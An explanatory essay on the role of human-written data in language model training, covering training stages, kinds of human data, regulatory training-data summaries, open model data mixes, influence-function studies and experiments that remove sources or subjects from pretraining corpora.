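# The role of human-generated data in training language models, and what would change if it were removed

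## What is human data, and what would it mean to remove it?

A language model is a computer program that estimates how likely each possible continuation of a passage is. It can write by picking one continuation after another. Developers fit the model to examples instead of programming its grammar and facts by hand, and most of the examples come from people, or from other models that learned from people. Developers first use enormous quantities of web pages, books and code. Later they add answers that people wrote on request, judgments about which of two answers is better, exercises with known solutions, and written rules of conduct. *Human data* means any text, recordings, demonstrations, judgments, tasks or rules that people produced and that developers use to train or test a model.

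Whether models could do without human data matters partly for practical reasons. Developers have already used almost the entire internet for training, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026). *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that good human-made examples are scarce, and that a system more capable than people might have little to learn from tasks that people set. The second point is conjecture, since such systems may never exist. The question also matters scientifically, because if two models are trained the same way except that one lacks a certain kind of data, the difference between them shows what that data contributed.

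### Predicting the next token

Before a model processes text, a small program cuts it into *tokens*, which are often words or pieces of words. The model then only predicts the next token from the tokens so far, and repeating this step produces a whole completion (Lambert, 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*). After "The cat sat on the", a model might give "mat" a probability of 1/2 and "sofa" 1/8, and spread the remainder over thousands of other tokens.

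Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows in the text. If the model gave the true token probability *p*, the penalty is −log₂ *p*, measured in bits. A probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, 1/4 costs 2 bits, and 1/1024 costs 10 bits, because 1024 is 2 to the tenth power. Certainty about the right token costs nothing. The average penalty over a text of *N* tokens is the *cross-entropy loss*:

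$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 P(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_i$ is the token at position *i* and $x_{<i}$ is everything before it. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/1024. The total is 13 bits, and the loss is about 4.3 bits per token. That is roughly the uncertainty of a choice among 20 equally likely tokens (2 to the power 4.3), and researchers call this number the perplexity. Since different models cut text into different tokens, van Duijn and colleagues recommend comparing models by dividing the total number of bits by the number of bytes in the text. After each batch of text, an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, so that the same tokens would have had a slightly lower loss.

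A model's loss is always measured on some particular text. A model that predicts English novels well may do badly on Finnish tax law or a DNA sequence. So human text has two separate uses, training models and measuring them, and researchers could stop training on it while still using it for measurement.

### The stages of training

Training starts with *pretraining*. The parameters begin as random numbers, and the model learns to predict the next token of a very large corpus. Lambert puts the usual size at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, which developers select from a collection 10 to 20 times larger. For most commercial models, developers keep the composition of the corpus secret, but the Allen Institute for AI published the data for every stage of training its Olmo 3 family of models. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists 5.93 trillion tokens for pretraining,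 76.1 per cent of them from ordinary web pages.

The product is a *base model*, which continues text. Lambert gives an example with the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, continues with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, as a list in an almanac might. Tülu 3, which developers built by further training a model from the same family, names Bush in a full sentence, adds his dates in office, and stops. Both models name the right president, but Tülu 3 has also learned to treat a user's unfinished sentence as a question.

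Everything after pretraining goes by the name of *post-training*, and three methods dominate it.

In *supervised fine-tuning*, the data consists of prompts, each with a good response. The model still learns to predict the next token, but the penalty counts only the tokens of the response, so the model learns to imitate whoever wrote it.

*Preference training* uses comparisons in which a judge sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old. One response describes the Apollo program and a spacecraft's descent, and the other describes people who built a special rocket and came home safely. A judge can easily choose between them, even though it is hard to write a formula for that choice. Developers use many such choices either to fit a reward model, which scores new responses, or to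 train the language model directly to favor the preferred responses over the rejected ones.

In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own responses rather than being shown any. Each response receives a score, and training makes the model more likely to write responses like those that scored well. The score may come from a reward model, in which case this stage continues preference training, or from a *verifier*, a program that checks the answer, for example by running tests on code or comparing a mathematical answer with the known one.

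The stages differ greatly in size. For OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) counts 939,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, 378,000 for preference training and 29,900 for reinforcement learning with a verifier. These counts do not directly measure influence, because a single reinforcement learning problem can produce many separately scored attempts, and a single preference can concern a whole page of text.

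The training stages also overlap in the kinds of data they use. Between pretraining and post-training, Ettinger and colleagues train their model on a further 100 billion tokens of selected material, in which they deliberately include instructions with answers and examples of step-by-step reasoning. Their base model has therefore already been trained on demonstrations, so a researcher who skips supervised fine-tuning and starts reinforcement learning from such a model has not removed that kind of data.

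### Six kinds of human data

It helps to sort human data by what people made it for and how developers use it.

| Kind | Example | Where it usually enters |
|---|---|---|
| Text written for other purposes | A forum post, a physics paper, a program on GitHub | Pretraining |
| Commissioned demonstrations | An answer that a contractor writes as a model of a good reply | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Preferences | A choice between two explanations of the moon landing | Preference training |
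| Tasks with grading criteria | A mathematics problem with its answer, a programming exercise with tests | Reinforcement learning |
| Records of use | A logged conversation between a user and a chatbot | Fine-tuning, filtering, testing |
| Written rules for model behaviour | A document of principles, often called a constitution | Preference training, through a judge who applies the rules |

The same document can count as a different kind of data depending on how it is used. WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations between members of the public and ChatGPT, is a record of use. Van Duijn and colleagues mention it as fine-tuning material for making models less toxic. Ettinger and colleagues tested base models on it and also used it, along with some other collections, as an example of good text for a classifier that selected web pages for the corpus. This second use lets the conversations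 shape what the model learns even if none of their text is in its training data. WildChat is also only partly human-written, since ChatGPT wrote the replies.

The written rules are unusually short for this list, at a few pages of principles compared with trillions of tokens. But when a judge applies them to every comparison, they influence an entire training stage.

### Data, design and inheritance

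People contribute design as well as data. They choose the network's architecture, write the training code and decide to reward next-token prediction. No experiment removes this human design, because an experiment can't be run without it.

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) is a useful test of the border between human design and human data. The experimenters start two small networks from random numbers. One writes programs for a very simple computer, and the other learns to predict the programs' output. Neither trains on any natural text. The human design includes the programming language (eight basic instructions and ten ready-made combinations) and the reward for the program-writing network, which the experimenters picked after trying several at small scale. But they also used human data for measurement, choosing the learning rates and similar settings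 that gave the lowest loss on a sample of web text and DNA. Cowsik and colleagues acknowledge this as limited leakage. "Limited" seems fair, since they tuned only four settings, which are too few to store facts from the text, though the text still had a slight influence on training.

Much more human influence gets in as *inherited human data*, which reaches a model through another model that was trained on human data. In Zhao and colleagues' definition of supervised fine-tuning, the worked answers come from human experts or from superior AI models. The training procedure is the same either way. Lambert remarks that much of the feedback in preference training, which once came from people by definition, now comes from AI. Ettinger and colleagues used an earlier OLMo model to write exercises about long scientific papers, then trained Olmo 3 on them.

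The term *synthetic data*, meaning data that a model or program produced, is a poor guide to whether data is free of human influence. A ten-line script that prints random sums produces synthetic data without using any human text. An essay by a chatbot is also synthetic, but nearly everything in it, from the spelling to the opinions, comes from text that people wrote.

Cowsik and colleagues distinguish two kinds of content in data, regardless of who made it. *Contingent information* is the facts and conventions of a particular world, such as Bush being president in 2006, which nobody can work out without data from that world. *Universal structure* is the patterns that recur in many kinds of data, such as copying, recursion and hierarchy. For example, a sequence that has repeated itself three times may well do so again. Their formula for the loss has a separate term for each kind. Contingent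 information and human data overlap, but they are not the same. The order of bases in a genome is contingent, but nobody wrote it. A model with no human data could therefore in principle still learn about the world from instruments, though it could hardly learn English spelling that way.

The definitions should let us say how much of a training example is human, even in hard cases. For example, a language model might solve a problem from an algebra textbook. A program then compares the final answer with the key at the back of the book, and developers add the problem and the solution to a second model's training data.

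The algebra problem is plainly human data, since a person wrote it for pupils, but in this use it counts as a task with a grading criterion. The checking program is design, although the answer key it relies on is data. The solution is both synthetic and inherited human data, because the first model learned from human text how to lay out algebra, which letters stand for unknowns, and how much to explain. The check doesn't change this, because it discards solutions with wrong answers and keeps every solution with a right answer, however it is written. The second model therefore learns the first model's way of writing solutions.

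Now suppose that the first model also invents the problem, in the form of a short program, and a computer finds the answer by running it. The textbook and its answer key are no longer needed. A second model trained only on such material gets no direct human data. It still inherits human data indirectly through the first model, unless the first model also learned from nothing human.

### Four meanings of "removed"

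To say that human data has been removed can therefore mean any of four things.

- **No new human data.** People stop supplying anything from now on, but everything that already exists stays in use. The algebra textbook is still available, and so is every existing model.
- **Partial removal.** One kind of data, or one stage's worth, comes out and the rest stays. Developers might delete all textbooks from the corpus, or run reinforcement learning without human-written tasks.
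- **No direct human data.** The model trains only on what a teacher model or its like produced, and the teacher trained on human data.
- **Complete removal.** There is nothing human anywhere, inherited data included. Only design remains.

Which meaning of removal matters depends on the question. The first is relevant to someone who fears that the supply of text will run out. Someone who wonders whether a machine would arrive at human concepts or values on its own needs complete removal, and can learn rather little from a model whose teacher was trained on internet text, even if that model's results are impressive.

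People most often confuse these meanings in claims of "zero data." The procedure in *Absolute Zero* resembles the altered algebra case: a model proposes small programming puzzles, a Python interpreter validates them and computes the answers, and the same model learns by solving them. In their results table, Zhao and colleagues list 0 training examples for their method and between 2,000 and 484,000 for rival methods. The figure is accurate for what it counts, but the algorithm starts from a pretrained base model, and the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models they used had been pretrained on human text. People also wrote the prompts that tell the model what sort of puzzle to propose. The experiment is therefore a partial removal, since it takes human tasks and answers out of only one stage of training. A new model trained solely on the resulting puzzles and solutions would have had no direct human data,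 and "zero" would have been a natural label for that case too.

An even weaker use of the word is what Zhao and colleagues call the "zero" setting, in which developers skip the worked reasoning and apply reinforcement learning straight to a base model, but keep a curated set of questions with answers. Ettinger and colleagues released an Olmo variant of this type, called RL-Zero, and they caution that most other studies of this type start from models whose earlier training data is undisclosed. If that data included the test questions, a meaningless reward can raise scores as much as a correct one, and nobody can tell what the model learned from reinforcement learning.

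Researchers can do this in good faith, because they count what their own stage adds and take the base model as given. Starting from nothing is also hard. Cowsik and colleagues note that nearly all earlier self-play research on language models began with pretrained ones, and they name a single exception, from 2024. Their own models are about as close as anyone has come to removing human data completely, and they have fewer than 25 million parameters. The smallest model in *Absolute Zero* has 3 billion.

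## Where does human data enter the training of current models?

Commercial language models take in human data both before and after pretraining. Developers must now report some of this data under Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content using a template from the EU's AI Office. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) write in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that the summaries are meant to increase transparency so that copyright holders and other affected people can exercise their rights. Enforcement of the requirement began on 2 August 2026.

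### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

The table compares OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) with Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. Common Crawl, which appears in both, is a public archive of web pages.

| Field | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
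| Images | More than 1 billion | More than 1 billion |
| Audio and video | More than 1 million hours of each | Not applicable |
| Public datasets | Common Crawl; others only by type | Common Crawl; others from GitHub, Hugging Face and elsewhere |
| Web crawler | GPTBot, about March 2013 to May 2026 | ClaudeBot, March 2024 to July 2026 |
| Commercial licences | "Other": partnerships that may include access to non-public archives | Yes, for text and images |
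| Other private datasets | Yes, for text, images, audio and video | Yes, for text and images |
| User data | Use of products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to privacy settings | Chats and coding sessions that users report or agree to share; possibly employees' use of internal models |
| Synthetic data | From GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and specialised internal and third-party models | From language, vision-language and speech-to-text models, without their names |
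| Other sources | Material from vendors and experienced professionals | Acquired physical texts |

The size bands are very wide. The top band for text starts at 10 trillion tokens and has no upper limit, so corpora of 11 trillion and 100 trillion tokens fall in the same band. Providers may add a more exact figure, and some do. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists 17 trillion tokens of text for Apertus 1.5, a family of open models.

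OpenAI and Anthropic probably differ less in their use of user data than their answers on the form suggest. The form has separate questions about interactions with "the AI model" and with the provider's other products. OpenAI answers no to the first and yes to the second, while Anthropic answers yes to both. A new model has few users before its release, so OpenAI's "no" can be literally correct even if the training data includes years of ChatGPT conversations with older models.

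Synthetic data brings in human data inherited from the models that generated it. OpenAI says one use of such data is to add examples in domains, languages, tasks or formats where specialised training material is scarce. It also names three of the teacher models, so a reader can trace the inheritance back one generation. Anthropic mentions speech-to-text models, which is odder because the same form lists no audio. Presumably the developers transcribed recordings and trained on the text. If so, the form lists transcripts of human speech as AI-generated data.

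These forms say little about people who are paid to produce data. OpenAI mentions professionals who create examples of real knowledge work, but not how many there are or what they cost. Anthropic lists "prompts and preference data" for reinforcement learning without saying who supplied them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that the company hires workers through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave. It also describes post-training as an effort to align the model's behaviour with the values in a written constitution. Together, Anthropic's two documents confirm four of the six kinds of human data: existing text, preferences, records of use and written rules. They don't say whether people wrote the tasks for reinforcement learning, or whether anyone was paid to write example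 answers.

OpenAI also published a *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, which covers all the company's systems in a few paragraphs. It lists public data, data from partners, synthetic data, and information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". It also acknowledges that the datasets may contain copyrighted works and personal information. The summary states that OpenAI started collecting data in about 2018, which seems inconsistent with the European form, where the crawling period starts in 2013. The earlier date may come from archived crawls that others made, though neither document explains the discrepancy.

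### What the disclosures leave out

Neither company gives the ratio of human to synthetic data. On the European template, providers state whether they used synthetic data, in which modalities, and from which models, but the template has no field for the amount. The form therefore does not show whether models wrote 5 or 50 per cent of Astra's training text. The forms also do not break the data down by training stage, so a trillion tokens of web pages and a few thousand expert answers count towards the same total.

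Providers omit even some of the information requested in the template. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, reports that no provider had listed the specific websites it crawled, and that most mentioned Common Crawl without giving the version. Common Crawl publishes dated editions, so a site owner who doesn't know which edition was used can't check whether a page was in it.

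AI Accountability Lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. Its *Methodology* defines transparency as information that is clear, structured, accurate and consistent, and usefulness as whether the people concerned can understand the training process and act on what they read. The lab's assessment, *Claude Opus 5* (2026), gives Anthropic's summary 56 per cent (C) for transparency and 49 per cent (D+) for usefulness. The assessors object, among other things, that Anthropic does not list the models that generated its synthetic data. The lab's running tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, gives Astra a C+ and a D+.

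The tracker shows that more providers now file summaries. The group had found 39 by early August and later counted 80, with 46 models still lacking one. In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, a critique published by Open Future in December 2025, Zuzanna Warso and Paul Keller could not point to a meaningful summary from any major developer.

But a good grade would not show how much of the training data is human and how much is synthetic. The grades measure how well a provider fills in a form made largely for rightsholders. Apertus 1.5 earns a B+ and an A+, yet in its summary the Swiss National AI Institute ticks the box for synthetic data and gives no further detail.

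Open Future also suggests why providers disclose so little. The large developers may all pretrain on roughly the same material, which is everything publicly available, and may not want to show it. This is a guess, and testing it would require the lists of crawled domains that providers withhold.

### What open models show

To find the actual proportions, we need models whose developers publish the training mix, and three families are useful here. Apertus comes from a Swiss collaboration led by the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the second version continues training from the first. Olmo comes from the Allen Institute, and *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports training on 6 trillion tokens, the same rounded total that it lists for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Nemotron comes from the chip maker NVIDIA,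 and its three latest reports are *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

| Stage | Model and report | Amount | Material | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Apertus 1.0, Xu and colleagues | 15 trillion tokens | Public text in over 1,000 languages | Mostly human |
| Pretraining | Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues | 5.93 trillion tokens | Web pages, 76.1%; other collections | Mostly human |
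| Pretraining, new web data | *Nemotron 3 Nano* | 2.5 trillion tokens | Common Crawl pages, rephrased pages, translations | Human, and model-written from human sources |
| Pretraining, new code | *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 173 billion tokens | GitHub code up to September 2025 | Human, apart from code that AI assistants wrote |
| Continued pretraining, stages 1 and 2 | Apertus 1.5 8B, Xu and colleagues | 2,189 billion text tokens | Web pages, PDFs, mathematics, code, law | About 84% or more human |
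| Continued pretraining, stage 3 | Apertus 1.5 8B, Xu and colleagues | 230 billion text tokens | The same types, with more mathematics and code | About 61% or more human |
| Midtraining | Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues | 100 billion tokens | Includes 0.9 billion of synthetic mathematics and 1.87 billion of synthetic reasoning | Mixed |
| Long-context training | Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues | Four steps of 50 to 63 billion tokens | Stage 3 material, long documents, questions about documents | Mixed texts, program-generated questions |
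| Supervised fine-tuning, largest speech set | Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues | About 640,000 conversations | Open chat collections | Text of mixed origin, with user turns in a synthetic voice |

The long-context questions are the clearest case of program-generated data in the table. A program counts how often certain words occur in a long document, and the model has to give the counts, or the program shuffles the document's sections, and the model has to restore their order. The program gets the answer from the original document, so no person or model has to write it, but most of those documents come from people.

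The three main stages of continued pretraining for the smaller version of Apertus 1.5, which has 8 billion parameters, contain about 4,011 billion tokens in total. Images with captions make up 32 per cent of these tokens, audio with transcripts 7 per cent, and text on its own 60 per cent, or 2,419 billion tokens.

In stages 1 and 2, educational web pages from the DCLM-Edu collection supply 47.5 per cent of that text, multilingual web pages 20.1 per cent and PDF documents 11.3 per cent. Smaller collections of mathematics, code and law add 5.3 per cent, bringing the clearly human share to 84.2 per cent. The remaining 16 per cent comes from collections that contain, or may contain, model-written text: translations, the synthetic collection SYNTH, a large mathematics set, and NVIDIA's web and code collections. In stage 3 the clearly human share falls to 61.1 per cent, mainly because Xu and colleagues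 cut general web text and nearly triple the proportion of NVIDIA code.

Taking 84.2 per cent of 2,189 billion tokens gives 1,843 billion, and 61.1 per cent of 230 billion gives 141 billion. The sum, 1,984 billion, is 82 per cent of all the text. The collections that might contain synthetic text therefore make up at most 18 per cent, and the synthetic text itself should come to less, because some of them also include ordinary human writing. But the true share could be higher, since web pages can contain unlabelled chatbot text. The calculation also leaves out the 15 trillion tokens behind Apertus 1.0, about six times as much text.

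Other open mixes use far more synthetic text. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists a pretraining corpus of about 23 trillion tokens, at least 16 per cent of which is synthetic. NVIDIA's specialist and instruction-style collections make up 2.92 trillion tokens (12.7 per cent), and synthetic reviews, questions, rewritings and translations of code add 0.83 trillion. The same NVIDIA release supplies 0.54 trillion tokens of actual code. The synthetic share is this high largely because of repetition. The specialist and instruction-style collections hold only 0.61 trillion distinct tokens, which the model reads between three and six times.

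Even this material originates with people. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on another model that uses NVIDIA's instruction-style collection, says that the language models Qwen3 and DeepSeek generated the collection by expanding a stock of mathematics and science problems into new questions with worked solutions, and by producing further questions from university-level texts. A model trained on the collection therefore gets human knowledge both from the source texts and from whatever Qwen3 and DeepSeek had learned in their own pretraining.

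With images, a single training example can pair a person's photograph with a model's description of it. For some collections, Xu and colleagues keep the original picture and have a vision-language model write a new caption where the caption is missing or uninformative.

After pretraining, training uses less data, as with OLMo 2, and models do more of the judging. Xu and colleagues build preference pairs from model responses that a judge model scores against rubrics, and they use a published charter to guide a further alignment stage for the 8-billion-parameter model. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA used what it still calls reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but a generative reward model gives the scores during training. Human preferences affect those scores only to the extent that they shaped the reward model.

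### People who shape the data without writing it

People also decide which text to leave out of training. For the multilingual web pages in Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues score every document with a small model called a quality classifier and keep the top-scoring 10 per cent in each language. They train the classifier on examples of good and bad text. The good examples include collections of instructions and of questions with answers. The bad ones come from the 50th to 75th percentile of another quality score, so they are fluent but not very useful. Plain rubbish would have been too easy to distinguish from the good examples.

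Based on the shares above, about 473 billion tokens of the smaller model's training text passed through this filter. The people who produced the good examples helped select all of that text, though most of them have probably never heard of Apertus. The WildChat conversations influenced Olmo 3 in a similar way.

Test questions also affect which sources enter the corpus. Before Xu and colleagues add a source, they train a small model for 40,000 steps on general web text and 10,000 on educational pages, then repeat the training with the new source in place of 30 per cent of the educational pages. They add the source only if scores on a standard set of tests improve. The people who wrote those tests therefore influence the training data, even if the developers keep the questions themselves out of it.

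Website owners can withdraw their text from training data. Many publish a robots.txt file that tells crawlers which pages to leave alone. The Apertus developers apply it retroactively, so a refusal today also removes the site's pages from older crawls. How strictly to apply the file is also a human decision. In MINT-1T, a collection of web pages with pictures, keeping only sites in a known database of robots.txt files would have discarded about 96 per cent of the material. Removing only sites known to have refused discards about 2 per cent, and the Swiss National AI Institute confirms that the developers chose this milder rule.

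Some deletions are much smaller. Xu and colleagues dropped 4,306 rows about the assistant's identity from one collection of voice assistant conversations, so that Apertus would not learn to describe itself as another system.

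## What do models learn from human text?

When the base version of Llama 3.1 continues "The president of the United States in 2006 was" with the right name, it uses English grammar and a fact about American politics, both learned from human text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes pretraining as the stage where a model learns the structure of language and builds broad knowledge of the world. Human text also contains procedures, such as the steps for solving an equation, which work on numbers that no document contains. Its millions of writers differ in period, education and opinion. The next word of a witness statement is easier to predict if a model has inferred who is speaking and to whom, so next-token training favours models that infer such things from the text so far.

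A model lowers the same cross-entropy loss by learning language, facts, procedures and this sense of the writer, so the loss alone doesn't show which text each came from. To find out, researchers can estimate which documents affected a particular answer from a finished model, or they can leave some text out and train again.

### Tracing an answer to documents

*Influence functions*, a technique from statistics, estimate how a model's answers would change if one document were removed from its training data. They do this by calculating the rate at which the fitted model would change if that document counted for slightly more or less. Measuring the effect directly would mean retraining the model without the document and comparing the answers, which would take too much computation to repeat for billions of documents.

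Suppose a model is a single number, fitted by averaging ten observations. The average is 5, and one of the observations is 14. Deleting that observation and averaging the other nine gives exactly 4. The influence calculation estimates this result without averaging again. The average moves by 14 − 5 = 9 per unit of extra weight on the observation, and deleting one observation out of ten removes a tenth of a unit. The estimate is therefore 5 − 0.9 = 4.1, close to the exact answer.

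For a language model with parameters θ, the influence of a document *x* on an answer is

$$\mathcal{I}_f(x) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(x,\theta)$$

The last factor gives the change in the loss on the document for a small change in each parameter. *H* is a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss on the rest of the training data rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. Multiplying the last factor by the inverse of *H* gives the shift in the parameters due to the document. The first factor converts this shift into a change in *f*, the log-probability of the answer. A score of 1 means the log-probability rises by 1, which makes the answer about 2.7 times as likely.

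*H* is far too large to compute for a model with billions of parameters. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) approximate it by treating the layers as independent and ignoring the attention parameters. They checked the method by removing the most influential documents from a fine-tuning set and retraining. Accuracy dropped significantly more than when they removed the same number at random. This is reassuring, although a fine-tuning set is much smaller than a pretraining corpus.

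Ruis and colleagues studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Scoring every document for even one question would take about as much computing as pretraining, so they sampled 5 million documents, or 2.5 billion tokens. They asked each model 40 factual questions, such as how high the tallest mountain is, and 40 that required a calculation. The smaller model did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, the larger one solved linear equations, and both found the slope of a line through two points.

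The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55 per cent of the factual questions put to the smaller model, and for 30 per cent of those put to the larger model, which got more obscure questions. For the calculation questions, the 500 most influential documents contained only two answers for the smaller model, both pieced together from separate documents, and none for the larger one. The sample did contain intermediate steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but in documents that ranked lower.

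The text that ranked highly for the calculations showed the method. For the slope questions, it included a JavaScript function that computes the slope and a multiple-choice exercise with the formula. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, whereas most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation. Some of the correlation came from the way the steps were laid out, but control questions that only looked alike mostly didn't show it.

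The models seem to have learned facts from documents that state them, and simple mathematics from many documents that demonstrate it. Another possible explanation is that the decisive documents for reasoning are so rare that the sample missed them. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, since the top documents were clearly relevant and actual answers in the sample ranked low. Their argument is convincing for school arithmetic, which is among the most common procedures in text. But a model's knowledge of a technique found in only a handful of papers might depend on those papers as much as its knowledge of an obscure fact depends on the few documents that state it.

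The same rankings provide some evidence that code influences reasoning. Documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were ten times as common near the top of the reasoning rankings as in the sample overall, and other code was twice as common. Code was also over-represented among documents that made the answers less likely, so it can hurt as well as help. Kandpal and colleagues cite earlier work in which code improved reasoning as well as programming. The rankings can't show how well a model would calculate if it had never trained on code, because a model can learn the same methods from other text. Ruis and colleagues identified by hand 20 highly ranked documents that gave the slope method, of which 7 used code and 13 used equations.

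### Leaving out a source

Removal experiments test such substitutes directly. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) left copyrighted books and newspapers out of the training data for Norwegian models. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) left out websites that refuse AI crawlers, and Kandpal and colleagues left out everything without an open licence. Other experiments removed whole areas of knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed biology text that could also be used to make weapons, and *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) removed everything written after 1913.

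| Experiment | Parameters | Training tokens | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| de la Rosa and colleagues | 7 billion | About 256 billion | The same model with the copyrighted text |
| Fan and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 100 billion to 1.7 trillion | The same model with the refusing sites |
| Kandpal and colleagues, small | 1.7 billion | 28 billion | The same model on other corpora |
| Kandpal and colleagues, large | 7 billion | 1 and 2 trillion | Other developers' models |
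| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | The same model without the filter |
| Luo and colleagues | 7.24 billion | About 140 billion | Other developers' models |

Models scored about the same on general tests when websites that block AI crawlers were left out of their training data. Fan and colleagues started with a collection of educational web pages and deleted every site that blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, which removed 8 per cent of the tokens. After training on 100 billion tokens, models averaged 42.5 on ten general tests with these sites and 42.8 without them. Also deleting 1,158 news publishers removed roughly another 4 per cent of the tokens and gave an average of 42.6.

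These tests are not very sensitive for such a small model. All three versions scored between 20 and 21 per cent on CommonsenseQA, about the same as guessing, since each question has five options. The slight advantage of the model trained without the refusing sites comes from a single test, Winogrande. If that test is excluded, the model is slightly behind, at 41.1 against 41.4. Still, a large loss of general ability would probably have shown up on at least one of them.

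The main reason for the small effect seems to be that other sites repeat the content. Fan and colleagues searched the corpus for long passages that also occur in *New York Times* articles. They found them in 0.354 per cent of documents before the deletion and 0.267 per cent afterwards, about three quarters as many. Many of these were republished articles. Other sources can also report the same events in different words, which a search for identical passages doesn't detect.

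The model did get worse at some tasks. Its score on questions about details in *New York Times* articles fell from 28.9 to 27.5. It also became worse at handling facts from tables and lists, and at rejecting false claims designed to mislead it. Fan and colleagues suspect that newspapers help models reject such claims. If so, future refusals to allow crawling could matter more, because reliable sites are more likely to refuse. According to a survey of earlier studies in *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), 60 per cent of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file block at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 per cent of misinformation sites.

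Norwegian has less other text to make up for a missing source. De la Rosa and colleagues compared models trained on two Norwegian corpora. One had 40 billion words and excluded copyrighted books and newspapers. The extended one had 82 billion words, 26 billion of them from those books and newspapers, and the model trained on it scored 6.73 per cent higher on average across 28 tasks. To find out which texts helped, they continued training the smaller-corpus model on one kind of text at a time. Newspapers raised the average by 6.37 per cent and nonfiction books by 3.22 per cent, while fiction lowered it by 1.40 per cent.

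The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because each continued model had 10,000 more training steps than the one it was compared with, and the extended corpus also had more foreign-language text, added to keep the proportions of languages steady. Comparing the kinds of text with one another is fairer. Even then, the result for fiction partly reflects the choice of tasks, which included translation, summaries and quizzes but no storytelling. The model with added fiction excelled at producing varied text.

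The benefit of copyrighted text nearly vanished when training started from Mistral 7B, which had already been pretrained, mostly on English text. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that a model with that much training may have little to gain from more text of any kind, or that Mistral's developers may already have used similar books and newspapers. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because Mistral hasn't disclosed its training data.

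The open-licence experiment removes text for a legal reason, but this also changes the kind of text that remains. Kandpal and colleagues gathered 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, much of it research, code, patents, government documents and old books. They excluded text generated by language models because its licensing status is uncertain, so their models inherited little human data from other models.

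In the small matched comparison, models trained on the openly licensed corpus scored higher than those trained on FineWeb, a widely used web corpus, on ARC, a set of school science questions, and on MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects. They scored significantly lower on three tests of everyday common sense. One of these, HellaSwag, asks for the most plausible continuation of an ordinary situation. Kandpal and colleagues cite a finding that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on personal blogs, tutorials, and writing about hobbies and sports, which their corpus mostly lacks because people rarely publish such text under an open licence.

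The larger models, called Comma, showed the same pattern. After training on a trillion tokens, Comma beat models with similar training budgets on more than half of the tests, with a wide lead in programming. It trailed them on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. The other models date from 2023 and 2024 and differ from Comma in more than their data. But since the matched comparison found the same weakness, the lack of everyday writing in Comma's training data is a plausible cause.

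### Leaving out a subject

O'Brien and colleagues removed about as much material as Fan and colleagues did, but got a very different result. They compiled a list of terms from papers on dual-use biology and discarded every document that contained at least two of those terms. This removed 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents, including many harmless ones. A milder version used a classifier to retain harmless documents in the last stage of training.

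The unfiltered model scored about 50 per cent on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46 per cent, so a score of 50 is little evidence of knowledge by itself. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also had the models rate each answer without seeing the others. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on tests outside biology did not drop noticeably.

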